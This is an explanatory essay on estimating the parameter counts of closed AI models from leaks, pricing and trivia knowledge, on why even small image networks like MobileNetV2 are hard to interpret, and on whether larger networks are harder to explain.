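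These numbers are consistent with each other, but invented numbers could be too. Hotz and SemiAnalysis nearly agree on the total parameter count but disagree on the number of experts, so at least one of them has part of the design wrong. Outsiders also can't tell whether the two had separate sources, so it is unclear how much weight their agreement deserves.

Later writers often repeat the figure without a warning. Erdil uses 1.8 trillion and cites no source for it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts it in the same column as the published counts of open-weight models, in a table of 201 models. Readers of the table may reasonably take it for a disclosed figure, although the paper's text lists GPT-4 among the proprietary models whose size needs estimating.

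### Estimating size from price and speed

People who can only send requests to a model can see how fast it answers and what it costs, and both depend partly on its size. To produce a token, a chip must read the active parameters from its memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, stored in one byte each, and runs on a single chip that reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, as NVIDIA's H200 does. One user can then receive at most 48 tokens per second. Spreading the model over more chips raises this limit but costs more. Serving many users together is cheaper per token, because they share each reading of the parameters, but tends to slow the answers.

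Erdil applied this reasoning in December 2024 to GPT-4o, one of GPT-4's successors. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier successor, managed at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of running costs, with H200 GPUs at $3 an hour, to work out how fast and cheaply scaled-down copies of GPT-4 could run. After allowing for a profit margin, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, with around 200 billion parameters, but thought this could easily be off by a factor of two.

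We can't use this method to find GPT-4's size, because it starts from GPT-4's supposed size. If Semafor's figure of 1 trillion parameters were right, the same reasoning would give 125 billion for GPT-4o. Prices also depend on the profit margin, the hardware, the number of users who share a chip and the number of bits per parameter, and OpenAI discloses none of these.

Erdil's broader finding, that models became smaller after GPT-4, is better supported. By late 2024 two open-weight models, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. Both are smaller than every estimate of GPT-4's size considered here. Erdil attributes the shrinkage mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT. A company with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more text, or by training it to match the output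 of a larger one. Erdil expected the next generation to grow again, with an 80 percent chance that most of its models would be larger than GPT-4. Because model sizes have fallen as well as risen, a model's release date and test scores are poor evidence of its parameter count.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

Li's method relies on trivia. A model can't work out the founding year of a small town from other facts, so if it can recall the year, it must have stored it in its parameters. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that can recall a larger number of obscure facts should therefore have more parameters.

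Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth has one about the year Eliot, Maine was founded (1810), and the seventh has one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Most of the harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database, or from records of computer scientists. To get full credit on a scientist, a model has to name both the person's field and one real paper, system, colleague or institution, because it could often get the field right by guessing.

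Six reference models of increasing ability determine the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Li dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, since these tend to be ambiguous. A later check removed another 89, mostly because two people or places shared a name, leaving 1,311 questions.

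A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 log₁₀N + 0.242

A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Every tenfold increase in N adds about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixtures of experts, N is the total number of parameters. Among the 41 such models, the total explains 67 percent of the variation in scores, while the number of parameters active for each token explains only 41 percent, as one would expect if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those a given token does not use.

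Li reports GPT-4's score, 68.6 percent, but gives no estimate of its size. Rearranging the formula supplies one:

N = 10^((0.686 − 0.242) / 0.159) = 10^2.792 ≈ 620

This calculation puts GPT-4 at about 620 billion parameters. Li's estimates for two models with nearly the same score are consistent with that figure. Li estimates 606 billion for Qwen3 Max, which scored 68.4 percent, and 634 billion for GPT-5.1, which scored 68.7 percent. Interpolating between them gives about 625 billion for GPT-4.

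The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. Li's 90 percent band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-4 it runs from about 195 billion to 2 trillion parameters. Semafor's figure is well inside the band, and SemiAnalysis's is just inside its upper end. Refusals may also have lowered the estimate. On the sixth tier, GPT-4 answered about a quarter of the questions correctly and a quarter wrongly, and declined most of the others, some of which it may have known. The knowledge test therefore neither confirms the leak nor gives a strong reason to reject it.

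On Li's line, GPT-4o's score of 65.4 percent corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, at the upper edge of the range Erdil estimated from prices. But the line makes GPT-4 only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, while Erdil's estimate is eight times. It also puts GPT-4 Turbo at around 1 trillion parameters, larger than GPT-4, even though Turbo was cheaper. Errors of the size Li reports could explain both discrepancies, as could differences in training data or in how readily each model answers "I don't know".

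To test the line, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and predicted its size from the rest. The prediction fell within a factor of two of the true size for 72 percent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 percent. These figures probably overstate the line's accuracy a little, because Li had already excluded models that refused unusually often or that later training had degraded. Some errors are much larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the line gives 2.2 trillion when the model writes out its reasoning first and 181 billion when it does not. The estimate for a closed model could be just as far off, and nobody outside the company would notice without knowing the true size.

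### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the code and found that some of the harder questions were ambiguous and that the scoring did not match its description. Each wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed freely could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero.

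This had a surprisingly large effect. Small models guess a lot, so raising their negative scores to zero helped them most and narrowed the gap between small and large models. That flattened the fitted line, so the same lead in score corresponded to a bigger difference in size. When the two researchers removed the adjustment and the ambiguous questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They presented this figure to show how much the estimate depended on the scoring, not as the model's true size.

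Li credits them in the revised version, which deducts nothing for wrong answers, so that no score can fall below zero in the first place. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li also shows what other rules would have given:

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Variation explained by size | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot occur | 91 percent | 4.7 trillion |
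| A quarter of a point | Raised to zero | 94 percent | 4.1 trillion |
| A quarter of a point | Kept | 93 percent | 3.0 trillion |
| One point | Raised to zero | 93 percent | 4.9 trillion |
| One point | Kept | 83 percent | 1.5 trillion |
| Two points | Kept | 72 percent | 0.97 trillion |

The rules that give the lowest estimates also fit the open-weight models worst, which is a reason to discount those estimates. But several rules fit about equally well, and their estimates still range from 3.0 to 4.9 trillion parameters. Li chose to deduct nothing because that rule has no settings to adjust, so readers can't suspect Li of tuning it towards a preferred answer. That is a good reason to choose the rule, but it doesn't make its estimate more accurate.

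GPT-5.5 also lies beyond the range in which anyone can check the line. The largest models used to fit the line are two from Moonshot's Kimi K2 series, with about 1 trillion parameters each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max could now extend the range to 2.8 trillion.

### Grok, Claude and the effect of refusals

The Grok models offer a rare test of the method on closed models. In November 2025 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 both use a model with 3 trillion parameters. Li estimates 2.1 trillion for Grok-3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok-4, with bands from roughly 0.6 to more than 6 trillion. The estimates are about a third too low, which is a good result for a method based only on trivia questions. But the two models share a base, so this counts as only one success, and a band that covers a factor of ten can contain the true size even when the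 estimate is far off.

The method does much worse with Anthropic's Claude models. Li estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li does not think the models shrank. The later ones decline many more questions, and since a refusal earns no credit, the method can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. On the fifth tier, Opus 4.6 scored 77 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 41 percent, gave wrong answers only 4 percent of the time, and declined most of the remaining questions.

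Two older Claude models differ even more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent of the fifth-tier questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85 percent. Their overall scores were 72.6 and 51.1 percent, which Li's formula converts to estimates of about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters.

Deducting points for wrong answers raises the estimates for cautious models and lowers them for models that guess. With a two-point deduction and negative scores set to zero, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. Li recommends treating the figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds. This assumes that the models still contain the facts they decline to give, which is plausible because their predecessors gave them, but outsiders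 can't check this from the answers alone.

### What a parameter count predicts

Estimating a hidden size from a score is unreliable, but the link between known sizes and factual knowledge is strong. Size explains 91 percent of the variation in scores among Li's 93 open-weight models. The link also seems stable over time. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that newer models scored hardly higher than older ones of the same size. The difference was 0.13 percentage points per month of later release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The outside researchers who criticised the size estimates tried several ways to overturn this result and failed.

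Parameter counts predict reasoning much less well than trivia knowledge. Among 30 open-weight models, size explains 52 percent of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 90 percent on Li's trivia questions. GPQA Diamond scores also rose by about 2 percentage points a month with size held constant, so a model with 33 billion parameters would be expected to score about 24 points higher than one of the same size from a year earlier. MMLU-Pro, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, falls in between, with size explaining 69 percent of the variation and scores rising by 0.8 points a month at constant size.

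Li argues that reasoning consists of general procedures, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, while each unrelated fact takes up its own space. The gap between the two kinds of test fits this explanation, but Li did not look inside any of the models to see where they store facts or procedures. If the explanation is right, many of the extra parameters in a very large model store more facts rather than make its reasoning more elaborate.

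## Why MobileNetV2 is hard to explain although it is small and public

MobileNetV2 is hard to explain even though it is small enough for one person to inspect every channel. Its convolutions produce 17,056 channels, so someone who looked at one a minute would finish in about seven weeks of normal working hours. That person would learn a good deal about what the network detects, but would still struggle to explain why it labelled a particular photograph "tench", because the label depends on how the channels combine.

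### Looking at one channel at a time

The simplest way to study a channel is to run many photographs through the network and pick out the ones that activate the channel most. Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead. A program starts from random noise, keeps the network's parameters fixed, and changes the pixels a little at a time in whichever direction raises the channel's activation. Training uses the same calculus to change the parameters instead of the pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates modern work of this kind to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 inspected an early image classifier called AlexNet. Its first layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

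A person can understand some channels in a minute, but not all of them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could interpret 767 units from nine image networks. Interpretability varied considerably, even among units in the same network.

*Network Dissection* (2017) automates the inspection by comparing each unit's activity with a collection of pictures in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. The score for a unit and a concept is the number of pixels where the unit is strongly active and the concept appears, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Suppose a unit is strongly active over 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two areas share 800. The unit's score for "dog" is 800 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 800) = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector if its score passes a threshold. Changing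 the threshold changes the number of detectors, but it hardly affected the ranking of the networks. The larger limitation is that the method can only find concepts that somebody has marked.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a newer method that uses short phrases, such as "a dog", instead of the marked pixels, and scores how well each unit matches each phrase. In the last layer of ResNet50v2, a larger image classifier, the method assigned 146 units to dogs, 34 to insects, 32 to food and 31 to birds. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dog breeds, so we would expect a network that has to tell those labels apart to have many dog units.

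The photographs that activate a channel most strongly, and synthetic pictures generated to do the same, don't show what the channel contributes when it is weakly active. It may be weakly active much more often than strongly active.

### How channels combine

Of MobileNetV2's 17,056 channels, 1,504 are in the thin layers at the ends of blocks, where the network does not clip activations. It makes little sense to ask what one of these channels means. Each thin layer feeds straight into another set of weighted sums, so an engineer could replace two of its channels, u and v, with u + v and u − v and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. The new channels would look quite different, but the network would still give exactly the same scores for every photograph.

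The other 15,552 channels are clipped, which ties each to a particular axis and makes them better candidates for labels, but most of them overlap. Sandler and colleagues designed the network on the intuition that the thin layers contain all the necessary information and the wide layers only accompany the non-linear step. In a block that widens 64 channels to 384, all 384 are weighted sums of the same 64 numbers before clipping, so 384 separate labels would exaggerate how many things the layer represents.

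Clipping also makes the effect of one channel depend on the others. Suppose a unit adds two channels, x and y, and clips the sum to the range from 0 to 6:

| x | y | Activation | With x switched off | With y switched off | With both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, a researcher who switched off one channel at a time would conclude that neither channel matters, although together they account for the whole activation. In the third row, x seems to have no effect only because y cancels it.

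Backups of this kind may help explain a result from the AI company DeepMind, whose researchers deleted units from image classifiers, singly and in groups. Deleting easily readable units, such as those that respond to cats, changed performance little, according to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018). In the ski resort experiment, a few readable units mattered a great deal, but that experiment measured accuracy on one label at a time. If a network with 1,000 equally common labels went from 70 percent accuracy to zero on one of them, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

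Switching off channels in pairs would reveal the backup in the second row. MobileNetV2 has about 145 million pairs of channels, and testing them all at a minute each would take 277 years. A computer can test them much faster, and many pairs hardly interact, but backups can also involve three channels or thirty.

Researchers can look for useful combinations without testing them all. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a method that collects hundreds of thousands of examples of units active together and visualises the combinations. The method showed that one classifier relied partly on noodles to tell woks from frying pans. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45 percent of the time. This counts as understanding if the standard is predicting behaviour on unusual inputs, but it covers only two of many labels.

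*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) tries a different grouping on a small network from the MobileNet family. It splits the network into subnetworks and lists the photographs and labels that each affects most. One subnetwork is easy to name because the label it affects most is "killer whale" or "grey whale" in all ten photographs listed. Another mainly affects the labels for ticks, tiger beetles, goldfish, face powder and shoji (Japanese paper screens), and it is hard to say what these have in common.

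### Mixed units and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic, or mixed, if it responds to things that seem unrelated. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of such cases, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

The standard explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations, but there are too few axes for each to have one to itself. Imagine that two thin-layer channels in MobileNetV2 represent five features:

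| Feature in the photograph | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wheel | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Water | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Leaves | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Writing | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The five directions are evenly spaced around a circle. A unit in the next layer can detect wheels by giving A a weight of 0.31 and B a weight of 0.95, adding a bias of −0.31, and clipping negative results to zero. A wheel then produces 0.31 × 0.31 + 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.31 = 0.69. Fur produces 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other three features also produce 0 after clipping. Four more units built the same way can detect the rest. Two channels can therefore carry five features, provided that only one is present at a time.

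If the photograph shows a wet dog, with both fur and water, the values add up to 0.19 for A and 0.59 for B. The fur and water units both come out below zero, so they are inactive, while the wheel unit has an activation of 0.31. The next layer therefore represents a wheel instead of fur and water. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, because such errors are then rare.

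Channel A activates strongly for fur, less strongly for wheels and writing, and negatively for water and leaves. Someone looking only at this channel would reasonably call it mixed, although every feature in the example has an exact direction.

Mixed units do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose the two channels carried only two features, with fur at (0.7, 0.7) and wheels at (0.7, −0.7). Both channels would respond to both features, but turning the axes by 45 degrees would separate them completely. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that researchers and funders often treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. For example, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define polysemanticity as one neuron encoding several features to make up for the limited number of neurons, so their definition already includes one possible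 explanation of it.

If superposition is the cause, researchers need to unmix the features before they can study them. They often do this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1, where it split some mixed units into cleaner features and found curve detectors that single units had not revealed. But researchers are then studying the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, which may leave out something the original network uses.

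### The dispute over how mixed units are

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish the standard view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was largely mistaken. He had helped make the unit for cats and cars famous as a co-author of *Zoom In*, but he now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, flames and the faces of foxes also activate it if they form a V, and rounded shapes lower its activation. If that is right, a set of pictures labelled "cat" and "car" but not "V shape" would have made an orderly unit look mixed.

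Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing comes from generalisation. During training, a unit that detects one concept starts to detect related ones too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He attributes the messy later layers of InceptionV1 to an outdated design. When he retrained it with newer design features but the same size and the same photographs, 99 to 100 percent of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret.

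In his best-known figure, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

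In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but in a different model and by a different measure. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, provides a better comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 percent, and now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. Because the network is the same, the increase must come from better tools or a looser standard, but it is hard to tell how much comes from each.

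Tests of prediction are more convincing than judgements about meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons really are mixed.

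Shone and Dunlap, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a related conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, is active both for the author of a Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so the mixing is not arbitrary. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still add one concept at one moment and an unrelated one at another, so the result is narrower than Cammarata's claim.

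Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that the essay changes the overall picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still seem to him to have mixed meanings. The objection has some force, because almost any two things have something in common if the description is vague enough. The description "V shape" is less open to this objection than most, since it correctly predicts that rounded objects will not activate the unit. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries about completeness, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could still be part of something sinister in combination with another.

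Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. In a transformer, the blocks pass information through a shared list of numbers, and each block's neurons form a wider list. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the shared list, which has much more need to save space, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too many errors. MobileNetV2's thin layers, connected by shortcuts, resemble the shared list, and its wide layers resemble the neurons. The analogy is only suggestive, but it implies that features might overlap in the 1,504 thin channels while the 15,552 clipped channels are fairly free of overlap.

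These percentages may not apply to MobileNetV2, which is neither a language model nor a version of InceptionV1. But someone spending seven weeks on its channels would need to know which view is right. If the standard view is right, many of their notes would be wrong or useless, and they would have to train a second network to separate the features before taking notes. If Cammarata is right, most of the notes on the clipped channels would be usable, though they might often be broad, since his smaller versions of InceptionV1 had, for example, one unit for many kinds of car where larger versions had several.

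Shone and Dunlap's approach would be easy to try on MobileNetV2's last 1,280 channels. Each channel has a weight for every label, so sorting those 1,000 weights shows which labels' scores the channel raises most. Labelling thousands of channels well would still not explain how they produce "tench" for this photograph.

### Heat maps and their sanity checks

A heat map explains one answer by colouring the parts of the photograph that counted most towards it. A widely used method called Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer. In MobileNetV2, each of that layer's 1,280 channels is a grid of seven squares by seven. The network averages each grid before the final layer's weighted sum, so the score for "tench" is

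score = b + (1/49) × the sum over all 49 squares of (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀a₁₂₈₀)

Here b and the w's are the final layer's bias and weights for "tench", and the a's are the channels' activations in a square. Grad-CAM uses calculus to measure how strongly each channel affects the score. In this network, the result is the channel's final weight divided by 49. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted activations in each square, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the grid over the photograph. Before it sets the negative totals to zero, the 49 totals add up to the score minus the bias. So Grad-CAM faithfully explains the last step of MobileNetV2, apart from the negative evidence it discards.

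The map leaves out everything before that step. Each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, but its value can depend on pixels anywhere in the photograph. Through all the layers, the 3×3 filters combine to cover a window 491 pixels wide, and the photograph is only 224 pixels wide. A map also shows where the network found something but not what it found. If the brightest patch for "tench" were over an angler's hands, the network might have detected the skin, the grip or the fin between the fingers.

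Some other heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. They ran the test on Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and on some small networks.

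Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the gradient back through the layers but discards negative values on the way, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every parameter was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. The maps looked convincing because they outlined the objects in the photograph. An edge detector, a simple program with no training, produced very similar pictures.

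In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that the network could only memorise the wrong answers. It learned more than 95 percent of them but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero as if it were evidence for the label.

Judging the maps by eye can mislead, because a map can still show the object after the numbers behind it have changed. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a picture fades in from a blank one. After several blocks of Inception v3 were given random parameters, the method's map of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird. But the new values, with their signs included, no longer correlated with the old ones, so pixels that had counted for the label might now count against it.

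*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) compares these randomisation checks with occlusion tests, which cover parts of a picture and measure whether the output changes as the heat map implies. It reports a gap between the two kinds of score, so the randomisation test alone is not enough to rank a method.

*Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* ran the randomisation test on MobileNetV2 itself, after retraining it and two larger networks to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. As the researchers randomised more layers, the Grad-CAM maps became clearly less similar to the originals. They tested only four X-rays per network, but the result agrees with the earlier one on Inception v3. They conclude that the maps give reliable insight into the visual signs behind a diagnosis, which is more than the test can show. The network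 that relied on the word "portable" could also have produced maps that changed when its parameters did. The test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the network's parameters, but it can't show that the network bases its diagnosis on medically relevant signs in the lungs.

### A network explained almost completely

Researchers have explained a few tiny networks much better. Barez and colleagues list several studies of arithmetic in what they call toy models. One of these, published by Nanda and colleagues in 2023, explains a transformer that had learned modular addition. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, the network returns the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17.

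The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it represents each number as a list of 128 values. That makes about 227,000 parameters, a fifteenth of MobileNetV2's total. Nobody told it how to add. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights and activations that it places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and going past the top of the circle takes care of the remainder. The network combines the angles by approximating two identities from school trigonometry:

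cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is correct. On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k. With k = 41, for example, the same wrong answer scores −0.65.

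Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. Removing the components for those five circles ruined the network's answers, and removing the others did little harm. Unlike a heat map or a list of channel labels, their explanation predicts the network's output for any input and identifies the parts responsible.

The task made this possible at least as much as the network's size did. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could run the network on all of them. The right answer is exactly defined, and mathematicians had already worked out how remainders relate to circles, so when the researchers saw waves in the weights, they had a theory to explain them.

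MobileNetV2's small size is not enough to make it easy to explain. Nobody has an exact definition of what a tench looks like in pixels, so there is none to compare the network's layers with. People train networks to recognise tench largely because they lack such a definition.

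## Whether larger networks are harder to explain

MobileNetV2 is small and still hard to explain, but a larger network could be harder still. The usual case for thinking so has four premises and a conclusion:

- a larger network has more parts to examine;
- interactions between the parts multiply faster than the parts do;
- the effort available for examining them does not keep pace;
- growth brings no simplifying structure to make up for this;
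- so people can explain a smaller share of a larger network.

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap could widen as models grow.

### More parts to examine

Comparing parameter counts does little to show whether larger networks are harder to explain. A person reading one parameter a second without stopping could read all of MobileNetV2's in about 41 days, but still couldn't say why it labelled a photograph "tench". The 1.8 trillion parameters in the leaked description of GPT-4 would take about 57,000 years, but this difference exaggerates how much more there is to examine in the larger network.

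Researchers mostly study units, and weights increase faster than units as a network gets wider. If each layer has 1,000 units, and each unit has one weight for every unit in the previous layer, then each layer has a million weights. Doubling the width to 2,000 units raises that to 4 million. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the general rule for transformers, whose parameters grow with the number of layers times the square of the width. The number of neurons grows only with the number of layers times the width. Widening a transformer until it has 100 times as many parameters therefore gives it ten times as many neurons.

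GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has about 430 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2 but only 18 times as many units (307,200 neurons compared with 17,056 channels). An inspector working full time who spent a minute on each unit would need seven weeks for MobileNetV2 and about two and a half years for GPT-2 XL. A team of ten could inspect GPT-2 XL in three months.

Engineers can enlarge a mixture of experts by adding experts instead of widening them, and doubling the number of experts doubles their neurons as well as their weights. Each of the 896 experts in a Kimi K3 layer has 3,072 neurons, so the 92 layers with experts have about 253 million. Spending a minute on each neuron would take one person about 2,000 years of forty-hour weeks.

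The inspector might not need to look at every neuron. If Li is right that very large models use many of their extra parameters to store more facts, many of the extra neurons could be irrelevant to a question about the model's reasoning, though somebody would first have to find out which ones.

### Pairs, groups and paths

A network with n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of units, so MobileNetV2's 17,056 channels form 145,445,040 pairs. GPT-2 XL has 18 times as many units but 324 times as many pairs, about 47 billion. The number of larger groups grows even faster with network size. MobileNetV2 has about 827 billion groups of three channels, and each extra channel doubles the number of possible groups of all sizes.

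Depth also makes networks harder to explain. Information in a transformer can pass through each block or bypass it, so a model with 80 blocks has at least 2⁸⁰ routes from input to output, more than a trillion trillion. Naseem's (2026) survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists "path explosion in deep networks" as a limitation of methods that trace information along particular routes.

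These counts cover possible interactions, most of which may be too weak to matter. Research on circuits depends on the hope that any one behaviour uses only a small part of the network. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search for that part as an optimisation problem. A program can then improve a candidate circuit step by step, as training does with parameters, without trying every possible circuit.

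The size of a circuit can depend on how researchers describe it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linear rule. A circuit with only a few features might therefore involve an unmanageable number of neurons. Larger networks certainly have more possible interactions, but whether an explanation has to mention more of them is an empirical question.

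### The difficulty of finding an explanation

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, offers a more rigorous version of this worry. Theorists call a problem tractable if the time grows as a fixed power of the size, so that doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. For many other problems, the time grows exponentially with every known method, at least on the worst examples.

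Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, apply this to explanations of single decisions. They consider models that take a list of yes-or-no features and return yes or no. One of their questions is the "minimum change required":

Given a model M, an input x and a whole number k, is there an input y that differs from x in at most k features and for which M(y) ≠ M(x)?

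For a linear model, a computer can find the fewest features that must change to reverse a decision by sorting the features by their effect on the score. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, and a bank approves a loan if 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 2x₄ − 3 is at least zero. An applicant with features 1, 1, 0 and 1 scores 3. Changing the first feature would lower the score by 3, the second by 1, and the third or fourth by 2. Making only the largest change leaves a score of 0, which the bank still approves. Making the two largest leaves −2, which it refuses, so the minimum is two features. A computer can sort millions of numbers very quickly, so this method is fast even for a long formula.

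In a network with hidden layers, sorting fails because the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. With 100 features, there are about 17 trillion ways to change exactly ten. Checking a proposed change takes one run of the network, but finding one may require a long search. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it in every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists strongly suspect that no such method exists.

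Their results for four questions are:

| Question about a model's answer | Decision tree | Linear model | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that alters it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of features guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
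| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Problems labelled coNP-complete are roughly as hard as NP-complete ones, and theorists believe those labelled Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete are harder. Networks do worst or tie for worst on every question, which fits their reputation as black boxes. Whether trees or linear models do better depends on the question.

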